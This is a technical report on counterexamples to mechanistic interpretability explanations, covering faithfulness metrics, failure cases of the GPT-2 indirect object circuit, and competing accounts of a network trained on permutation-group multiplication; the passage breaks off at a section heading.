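# Catalogues of Counterexamples in Research on the Internals of AI Models

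## What counts as a counterexample to an explanation of a model's internals?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on data. Engineers choose the training procedure, but it doesn't explain why the weights it finds work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to find an explanation as reverse engineering in three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. If a hypothesis fails its test, either the split or the hypothesis has to change.

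Papers in the field mostly report hypotheses that passed their tests. In their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that existing work often shows results on carefully selected examples and may leave out negative results and failure cases. Before discussing the omitted cases, we need to know what an explanation of a network looks like and what would make it wrong.

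### Parts, interventions and readouts

The language models behind current AI assistants are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to these numbers. All the numbers the network computes between input and output are its *activations*. Suppose one activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If raising or lowering it also shifts the output towards or away from blue things, Barez and colleagues would say that it corresponds to the concept "blue".

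*Attention heads* are the components that move information from one token's position to another's. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C next, because C followed B earlier. In a small two-layer transformer, two heads produce this prediction. The first writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. The second, called an induction head, attends from the final B to the position containing information about the earlier B and raises the probability of the token there, which is C. The same mechanism would let a model complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The two heads and the connection between them form a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out one task.

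*Ablation* is the simplest way to test such an account. Researchers replace a component's output with a neutral value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and see what changes. Zeroing the first head removes the trace of B, so the model should lose its preference for C.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which a model should continue with a number above 73. A researcher can run the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, save the activations, and copy one of them into the 1973 run. If the model now gives substantial probability to an end year like 1940, the copied activation carries information about the start year.

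To test a whole circuit, researchers replace everything outside it and leave the circuit itself running. *Faithfulness* is how closely the output of this reduced network matches that of the full one. In one version that Shi and colleagues give, with $M$ for the model, $C$ for the circuit and $s$ for a score on the task, it is

$$F(M,C)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\big|\,s(M(x),y)-s(C(x),y)\,\big|,$$

an average over the prompts $x$ (with their reference answers $y$) in a dataset, where lower means more faithful. For the war sentence, the score is the gap in probability between end years that come before the start year and end years that don't. If the full model scores 0.80 on a prompt and the circuit 0.74, that prompt contributes 0.06 to the average.

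The last two tools read activations instead of changing them. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recover some property from a model's activations. For instance, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of the language model BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

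A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, a person can name each feature. Barez and colleagues illustrate a known problem with a feature labelled "starts with S". It may not activate on the token "short", because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction and activates instead. Someone relying on the label would then wrongly predict that the "starts with S" feature responds to "short".

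### An explanation as a stand-in for the network

The "short" case looks like a counterexample to the label "starts with S", but the label doesn't define which tokens it covers or how strong a response should be. Méloux and colleagues offer a way to specify these details in a paper that first appeared in December 2025 and that they have since revised. They treat an explanation as a *surrogate model*, a simpler stand-in that has to give the same answers as the network to some set of questions. Defining an interpretability task then means making three choices.

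- $\mathcal{E}$ is the class of stand-ins to choose from, for example all subgraphs of the network, or all linear classifiers on one layer.
- $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions $q$. A question may concern an ordinary run ("what does the network output on this prompt?") or an intervention ("what would it output with this head set to zero?").
- $D$ measures the error, that is, the distance between the network's actual answer and the stand-in's answer.

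Write $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for the true answer, where $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs under study, and $S_e(q)$ for the answer that the explanation $e$ gives. The average error of $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

and the best explanation in the class is the one with the lowest average error. For a probe, the question is which label goes with a given activation, and $D$ is the classification loss. For a circuit, the question is what the network outputs under a given ablation, and $D$ might be a divergence between the two output distributions. Méloux and colleagues don't tell anyone which $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ or $D$ to pick. Their point is that every method already picks some, usually without saying so.

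A definition of a counterexample needs two further ingredients, a scope and a tolerance. Let $Q$ be the set of questions that the explanation claims to cover, and $\varepsilon$ the largest error that its authors are willing to call a success. Then a **counterexample** is a question $q$ in $Q$ with

$$D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)>\varepsilon.$$

A counterexample to an explanation is a question within the declared scope on which the explanation's error exceeds the declared tolerance. This definition is original to this report, but its parts come from the framework.

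The definition is useful only if each question is narrow. The framework allows the question "What is the average effect of this head over all prompts?", but because it asks about an average, no single prompt can count against the explanation. So a question here normally covers one input, with or without an intervention.

Researchers declare a tolerance less often than a metric, but Shi and colleagues declared one. They tested whether a circuit and the full model outscore each other equally often, and allowed the proportion to differ from one half by up to 0.1. Two circuits in networks compiled from known programs passed, and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers failed. But the test is applied to the whole dataset at once, so a circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

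### Why a low average is no protection

An invented example shows the difference. Two rival circuits for the war sentence are compared on 1,000 in-scope prompts, with a tolerance of 0.1. Circuit P is nearly perfect on 980 prompts and badly wrong on the 20 whose start year falls in the last two years of a century. Circuit Q is slightly wrong on all 1,000.

| | Error on 980 prompts | Error on 20 prompts | Average error | Counterexamples |
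|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit P | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.028 | 20 |
| Circuit Q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0 |

P is the better explanation by average error, and Q is better by counterexamples. Neither ranking is wrong, but the average depends on how often each kind of prompt appears, which can change. If half the prompts had late start years, P's average error would rise to 0.455 even though the circuit and the network were the same. The list of P's counterexamples would still contain the same kind of prompt, and it would also indicate where to look for the missing part of the mechanism, which the average of 0.028 does not.

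Real circuits behave like P more often than one might hope. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared circuits with full models prompt by prompt, separating the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. One of their tasks is to fill in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, choosing from 14 candidates. Earlier researchers had found a circuit of eight heads for this task in a small transformer. Under one common ablation, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.017, where 1 means that its average margin for the correct answer equals the full model's. Yet the circuit picks the same name as the model on only 77.1% of the prompts the model gets right and 35.8% of those it gets wrong. The average margins are close because prompts where the circuit's margin is too large offset prompts where it is too small.

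On multiple-choice science questions they found a similar gap in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduces 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors made up 38% of the examples from which they extracted the circuit, so a shortage of errors can't be the whole reason. (The best-studied circuit of all, which identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small, shows a still wider gap.)

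If the claim is that a circuit reproduces the model's choice, every flipped answer is a counterexample, even when the choice was a close call. Closeness does bear on why the circuits fail. Models tend to err on close calls, where a small disturbance can flip the answer, so the circuits might fail on close calls in general and have no special trouble with errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation, and their results partly support it. For a Llama model on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections agrees with the model on 80.0% of all correct prompts, 54.9% of errors, and only 46.7% of correct prompts that are as close as the errors. In other settings, a gap between correct prompts and errors remains after matching for closeness.

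Some counterexamples never show up on ordinary runs. Méloux and colleagues work through a network small enough to check by hand. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, $A=X$ and $B=X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose the proposed circuit contains only $A$, with $B$ ablated to zero. It gives the right output on both inputs, so its error on ordinary runs is zero. But forcing $B$ to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, while the circuit still outputs 0 because it has no working $B$.

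Whether this is a counterexample depends on the scope of the claim. A claim that $A$ suffices to produce the output on ordinary inputs still stands, but a claim that $A$ is the mechanism also covers interventions on the rest of the network, and those show it is false. The circuit with only $B$ fails in the same way, with the two nodes swapped, and only the circuit with both nodes passes every test. Without interventions, three of the four possible circuits fit the evidence perfectly, and nothing favours one over the others. This is a failure of *identifiability*. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, and each counterexample is a test that removes at least one of them.

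### Four possible targets

The claims discussed so far are each about one model. For example, "These eight heads complete documentation strings in this four-layer transformer" specifies the components, the task and the network. One prompt on which the model departs from this claim by more than the allowed tolerance shows that the claim is false as stated. A small change often fixes it, such as adding a head or narrowing the scope.

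Other claims cover many models. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines *universality* as the hypothesis that the same features and circuits reappear across architectures. A counterexample here is a whole network that performs the task in a different way. How far it undermines the hypothesis depends on the version. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. Two models that run the same algorithm on differently arranged activations contradict only the strong version.

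A counterexample can also target a method. Méloux and colleagues treat a method as an estimator that takes a finite set of recorded activations and outputs an explanation. Its proponents claim that these explanations are right for some range of networks. Refuting that claim requires a case where the right answer is known independently of the method, such as a network compiled from a written program, or one with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find. The silent "starts with S" feature can count against both a single explanation and a method. It refutes the label on one feature in one dictionary. If the same thing happens across many dictionaries because of the training objective, as researchers who study absorption argue, it is also evidence against reading features off sparse autoencoders without further checks.

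The broadest explanations are general hypotheses about how networks represent things, and what counts as a counterexample to them depends almost entirely on their wording. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The strong form covers all concepts, so a single concept with an irreducibly nonlinear representation refutes it. Barez and colleagues list several kinds of counterexample, including features spread over multiple interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. The weaker form claims only that *some* concepts have linear representations, so no case can refute it, and for the same reason it predicts little about the next concept anyone examines. Changing "all" to "some" after a counterexample removes most of the hypothesis's content, and a good record of the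 counterexample would show this.

### Failed experiments and cases out of scope

A negative result can be uninformative about the claim being tested. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists ways this can happen with patching. The altered prompt may push activations outside the range the network normally produces, making the measured effects spurious, and changing the output metric can change how components rank by importance. Software bugs and small samples can also produce misleading results. A result should count as negative only if the test could have detected the effect had it been there.

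The two-node network shows a subtler version. Ablating $A$ doesn't change the output, because $B$ still carries the input through, but this doesn't mean that $A$ plays no part. The experiment refutes the claim that the network *needs* $A$, but doesn't test whether $A$ is enough. Large networks have many such backups, so an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence until someone has written down what the explanation predicted.

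One case is enough for a counterexample, but estimating how common counterexamples are takes a larger sample. Zhang and colleagues left two tasks out of their comparison because the models made only seven errors on one public test set and five on the other, too few for a decent estimate of how many errors the circuits reproduce. Even those few errors could include a counterexample.

Disputes about counterexamples are more often about scope than about bugs. If a circuit is meant to explain how a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", its failure on "Which is larger, 73 or 45?" is not a counterexample, though it may be worth recording as a limit on how far the circuit extends. Scopes in this field tend to be narrow. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.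 Disputes arise when a paper tests a narrow claim but has a title that implies a broad one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier evidence that explanations can look faithful on the data that produced them and then fail to generalise. Whether such a failure is a counterexample depends on what the original paper claimed, and if it claimed nothing definite, the fair entry is "scope not stated".

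Researchers can narrow an explanation's scope after a test, but this makes a new claim, and the old claim keeps its counterexamples. For example, the researchers who proposed circuit P may be tempted to respond to the 20 bad prompts by saying that they never meant to include late start years. They may also be tempted to raise the tolerance, since circuit P has no counterexamples with $\varepsilon$ at 0.95. The definition can't prevent these changes, but it makes them visible if somebody wrote down the scope and the tolerance before the test.

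Declaring an explanation's scope also makes it possible to prove that no counterexample exists within that scope. *Certified Circuits* describes concurrent work that uses formal verification to certify a fixed circuit's faithfulness under small changes to the input. These guarantees apply only within the specified range of changes. Outside that range, failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

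The case for collecting counterexamples depends on failures forming patterns, as the late start years do. A single new counterexample may add little, because counterexamples are common if, as Barez and colleagues report, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it explains. A pattern can show what an explanation has left out, or that explanations of two different models fail in the same place. Nobody can see such patterns while each failure is reported in a separate paper with its own metric and its own unstated scope. Systematic, comparable records of where explanations fail might be as useful to the field as the explanations themselves.

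## Where does the best-studied circuit in GPT-2 fail?

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, few enough for researchers to study head by head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of how the model performs a task.

The task is *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100 and with common words for places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time.

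Their main measure is the *logit difference*, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's and leaves out all other tokens. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task, presumably because the right name there has to score higher than every other token.

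### How the circuit picks a name

The proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues traced these steps through 26 heads, working backwards from the output. At each stage they used a narrow form of activation patching that changes only the signal from one head to chosen later parts of the network.

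The circuit starts at the second "John". Three *duplicate token heads* attend from there to the first "John" and detect that the name is repeated. Six other heads detect the repeat in two steps. Two *previous token heads* copy information about "John" onto the word after its first occurrence, and four *induction heads* then attend from the second "John" to that word. Induction heads usually help a model continue repeated text, but here they indicate the position of the first "John".

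Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. They pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position signal, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured John. When they replaced only the name signal with one for a random name, the difference was still 2.45.

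Three *name mover heads* attend to earlier names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. The S-inhibition signal steers them away from both occurrences of "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary". Two *negative name mover heads* instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the model's losses when it is wrong.

Switching off all three name movers unexpectedly lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the circuit's last eight heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues called these *backup name mover heads*. They suspect that the heads result from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and so favors spare capacity.

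### The original tests and a stricter one

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with the same grammar but three different names. For example, Mary and John might go to the store and Paul might give a drink. The average logit difference is $F(C)$ when only the circuit $C$ is intact and $F(M)$ for the full model.

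Their *faithfulness* test compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Their *completeness* test checks whether circuit and model still match after the same damage to both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. This guards against the problem in the two-node network of the previous section, where a circuit containing only $A$ looked perfect until somebody disturbed $B$. There are too many sets to try them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, which gave small gaps, and then ran a search that built up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

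The *minimality* test checks for unnecessary heads in the circuit. Every head passed, meaning that removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, given a suitable choice of other heads to remove first.

Each set $K$ with a large gap is a counterexample to the claim that the circuit is complete, so the first counterexamples appeared in the same paper as the circuit. They weren't easy to learn from, since most of the sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. Measuring only faithfulness would not have revealed the problem, because a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, was about as faithful as the full circuit.

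Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model identifies the subject by its repetition, then repeating the indirect object should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%. The prediction succeeded, although they concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. However, the three-step algorithm has no name left to output when both names occur twice, and the model still ranked the right one higher on more than three quarters of such prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* (2024) examines prompts that break the algorithm's assumptions and investigates whether the model handles them with the same heads, the same heads working differently,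 or other heads.

Redwood Research, where most of the team had worked on the circuit, developed a stricter test. *Causal scrubbing* requires an explanation to specify which paths through the network matter, then replaces the activations everywhere else. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before. The version in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* takes the replacement activations for each test prompt from a single other prompt.

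Alexandre Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, ran a similar test on it with 100 prompts. The fairest version left the MLPs unchanged, because the original study had done so. MLPs are the layers that process each token's numbers separately, between rounds of attention. In that version, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference. It kept 22% in a stricter version that preserved only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit.

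The 50% is an average over 100 prompts, and the results vary widely between them, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. The average has a standard error of about 6 points, but if the results are roughly bell-shaped, the scrubbed model would give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on about one prompt in five.

Variengien gives two reasons for the drop from 87%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt does more damage than replacing them with averages, and scrubbing preserves only particular paths, whereas the original test preserved whole heads with all their inputs. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than it had seemed from the faithfulness score, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

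### One million pairs of prompts

Averages don't show which prompts go wrong, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the worst cases in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They examined this circuit, the eight-head docstring circuit, and a circuit in GPT-2 small for the "greater-than" task, which is the war sentence from the previous section.

For each task they drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and combined them in every possible way, which gives a million pairs. They ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, filled in everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt, and compared the output with the full model's. Their measure was the KL divergence,

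$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C)=\sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)},$$

where $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the model is nearly certain of one token, it is roughly $-\ln$ of the circuit's probability for that token, so a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives the model's answer about one chance in 150.

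| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | Maximum, any pairing | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The two columns for matched pairs come from a rerun with more restricted pairing.

In the worst pair of prompts for the indirect object circuit, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives a basketball. In the corrupted prompt, Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel gives a drink. The model outputs "Tiffany", but the circuit outputs "them", which would fit the corrupted prompt.

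Kisses and necklaces appear often among the worst cases, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when an object is romantic. The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this because they contain only six different ordinary prompts, of which three involve a basketball, two a necklace and one a kiss. The full million pairs support the idea better. Among the dataset's eight objects, the highest divergences are especially large for "kiss" and "necklace", though the circuit also does badly on some others.

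In the docstring task, by contrast, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, a Python function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicts "file" as the next argument, although that word isn't in the ordinary prompt.

How many pairs does a search like this need? uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved a result for percentiles. Suppose we want an upper bound on the true $p$-th percentile, $x_p$, from $n$ independent draws. Choose a safety margin $\varepsilon$, sort the draws, and take the one at position $\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil$ from the bottom as the estimate $\hat{x}_p$. Then

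$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p\ge x_p)=F_{\mathrm{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil-1;\;n,\,p\big),$$

where $F_{\mathrm{Binom}}(k;n,p)$ is the chance of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials that each succeed with probability $p$.

For the 99th percentile, a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, the paper's table lists 1,049 draws. The method then uses the sixth-largest value as the bound, which is valid as long as at least six draws come from the true top 1%. On average about ten do, and the chance of at least six is 95%. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder general-purpose bound, would require 59,915 draws for the same guarantee.

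The million freely mixed pairs behind this guarantee are not independent, because each prompt appears in a thousand of them. Counting them cautiously as 1,000 draws gives 93% confidence for the same percentile and margin. A bound on the 99th percentile also doesn't limit how bad the worst 1% can be, and the rare failures are in that 1%.

### Does the free mixing weaken the result?

Earlier researchers had paired prompts for the indirect object task more carefully, changing only the names in the corrupted prompt and keeping the place and object the same. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend their freer pairing by arguing that the three-step algorithm doesn't use places or objects, so changing them outside the circuit should do no harm.

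This test is fair to the algorithm but harsh on the circuit. Wang and colleagues claimed that the circuit preserves the difference between two names' logits when averages replace the other heads' outputs, not that its top prediction would be a name rather than "them".

Some figures from the mixed run are also puzzling. In the tenth-worst pair, the divergence is 13.35, yet the model and the circuit both rank "Erica" first. If the circuit gave "Erica" a probability of even 10%, a divergence of about 2.3 would be more plausible. The matched rerun is therefore safer evidence.

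With matched pairs, the mean divergence for the indirect object circuit falls from 5.15 to 0.59, so most of the average discrepancy came from the mixing. Large failures remain, with a maximum of 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst pairs listed for this run, the model predicts the indirect object and the circuit predicts the subject. For example, when Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace, the model answers "Stephen" and the circuit answers "Jacob". These failures are more damaging than the earlier ones because the circuit gets the sign of the logit difference wrong, so it fails on the original measure as well.

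Chance may have contributed to the results for three of the ten pairs, where the corrupted prompt happens to contain the subject's name. This could have made the circuit favour that name. Eight of the ten pairs involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring.

The greater-than circuit does very well in the rerun, with a maximum of only 0.60. Its worst listed prompt is "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15". The model's top three continuations are 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, but the circuit seems to have lost the model's preference for round numbers.

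A circuit can hold up on difficult prompts without having the right parts. Shi and colleagues tested whether removing a circuit also removes the information needed for the task, and whether all of the circuit's connections are necessary. The greater-than and indirect object circuits failed both tests. They could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so neither is an arbitrary piece of the network.

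### How errors vanish in an average

In the worst listed pairs for the indirect object circuit, the model is right and the circuit is wrong. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that the opposite failure, where the model makes a mistake and the circuit doesn't, is far more common.

They tested the original 26 heads and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three select circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, whether or not the model is right. A circuit agrees with the model on a prompt if both favor the same one of the two names. The table shows how often each circuit agrees with the model when averages replace the parts left out of the circuit.

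| Circuit | Model right | Model wrong | Model right, close calls | Model wrong, close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The original circuit's normalised faithfulness in this test is 0.956, where 1 is a perfect average match. The score can be this high even though the circuit reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors, because those errors are rare. Of 100,000 test prompts, the model got 99,116 right and 884 wrong. The circuit agrees with it on about 98,620 of the right answers and 134 of the wrong ones, for an overall agreement of 98.8%. Overall agreement would have been 99.5% if the circuit had reproduced every error and 98.6% if it had reproduced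 none, a difference of less than one percentage point.

The circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on 98.8% of prompts. A rule that ignored the network and always named the indirect object would agree on 99.1%, yet it explains nothing about how the model works. The circuit disagrees with the model on about 500 of the 99,116 prompts that the model gets right, and on about 750 of the 884 that the model gets wrong.

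The last two columns of the table show whether close calls explain the gap here, as they partly did on the science questions. Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the 884 errors with correct prompts on which the model's margin between the two names was within 0.1 logits of its margin on the error. On these pairs, the original circuit reproduces 94.9% of the model's right answers and 14.8% of its wrong ones. Close calls explain some of the gap for EAP-IG and very little for the other three circuits. A smaller gap also remains after matching when activations from another prompt replace the averages.

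The gap isn't inevitable. On the docstring task, with averages, an EAP-IG circuit reproduces 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. It does worse than the original docstring circuit on correct answers but much better on errors.

### A repair and its price

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a circuit that reproduces the model's mistakes by giving errors more weight in the ACDC search, so that they counted for half of the total. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on prompts the model gets wrong, but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on prompts it gets right. Over 100,000 prompts, 884 of which the model gets wrong, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

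Adding to the original circuit worked better. The search covered 3,574 possible additions, each of which restores one head's output at one kind of position in the sentence, such as the indirect object or the final word. It favoured small sets of additions that reproduced the model's errors without losing correct answers, and it selected 63 additions. The model got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. On those 225, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

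The larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. That is a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000, or 0.12 percentage points of overall agreement, so the overall figure alone would have given almost no reason to make the change.

The extended circuit is more than three times as large as the original, which already took seven classes of heads to describe. It retains about 88 head outputs per prompt, up from 26. Some of the improvement comes from size alone, since random additions with the same structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of errors, but the best of them reached only 41.3%. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the subject, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

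In a later check on another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit Zhang and colleagues had set. The repair is real, but it reduces this agreement more than the main test suggests.

### What the object has to do with it

The additions matter mainly for what they revealed about the mechanism. In one error, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The original circuit predicts "Sara", and its three-step algorithm does not take into account the object being given, in this case a bone.

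Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 new errors that the extended circuit made. They replaced the object with "snack" only in the information that the added heads read from the object's position, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. So the object influences which name the model picks, and much of that influence passes through the S-inhibition heads, which are supposed to suppress the subject.

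A further experiment, in the opposite direction, patched only the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, which then chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The original heads can therefore reproduce the model's mistakes if they receive that signal, but the 26-head account did not include its source.

The circuit also omits five heads in the first layer that alter how the model represents the indirect object's name, which changes how readily the name movers retrieve it later. Patching in that change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

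None of this contradicts the roles that Wang and colleagues gave to the attention heads. Describing the bone's influence as a change in subject inhibition depends on those roles. But their account explained the model's choice by the names and their positions, and their tests gave no reason to look at the object. That reason came from two sets of failures. In the first, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the circuit's worst cases depend on the object. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues traced a route by which an object changes the answer.

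The two papers may describe the same missing mechanism or two different ones. The worst cases from 2024 are mostly prompts that the model gets right, the errors from 2026 are all prompts that it gets wrong, and the experiments with "snack" don't identify which property of an object matters. Readers also can't compare the two sets of failures directly, because one paper ranks pairs of prompts by divergence and the other counts flipped names. If both had recorded their failing prompts in a common form, a reader could check in a few minutes whether kisses and necklaces are unusually common among the 884 errors.

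## When two analyses disagree, which one is wrong?

In 2023, two research teams studied small networks with the same design, trained on the same task, and published different accounts of how they work. A year later, a third team found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but that neither explained how the neurons work together. The task was pure mathematics with 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers could check each account thoroughly. Disputes like this are hard to judge in language models because nobody can try every input.

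### One network, two mechanisms

The task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. The 120 possible rearrangements form a *group*, called $S_5$, in which combining any two members gives another member and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The network turns each of its two inputs into a list of numbers, adds the lists, and replaces every negative total with zero, a step known as ReLU. It then scores each of the 120 possible answers with a weighted sum of the results.

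Three playing cards, which have only six arrangements, are enough to show both proposed mechanisms.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Think of the three cards as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each shuffle is then a symmetry of the triangle: one leaves it alone, two rotate it and three reflect it. Each symmetry has a 2×2 matrix $\rho$, and multiplying two of these matrices combines the two shuffles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the score of a candidate answer $c$ would be

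$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is the right answer, everything cancels to the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. Every wrong answer has a trace of 0 or −1.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each neuron instead checks where one card ends up. Suppose a neuron tests whether two shuffles in a row move the card in position 1 to position 3. The first shuffle moves that card to some position $j$, and the second moves the card in some position $i$ to position 3, so the card reaches position 3 exactly when $i=j$. The neuron can check this by adding a number for $j$ (2, 0 or −2 for $j=1,2,3$) to a number for $i$ (−2, 0 or 2 for $i=1,2,3$), because the total is zero only when $i$ and $j$ match. A positive total means the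 card went elsewhere, and a partner neuron with reversed signs detects the negative totals. Enough of these tests leave only one possible answer. The shuffles that send a given card to a given position are an example of a *coset*.

The two mechanisms sound quite different, but they can produce the same scores. For three cards, counting the cards that a candidate sends to the right place always gives the trace plus one:

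| Candidate answer | How many | Trace | Cards in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two cards swapped | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| All three cards wrong | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Chughtai and colleagues found that two traces explain 84.8% of the variance in their $S_5$ network's scores. A network that counts cards would show the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence for matrix multiplication than it seemed. Stander and colleagues proved a similar relationship for larger groups, under conditions that their networks met.

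### The evidence that conflicted

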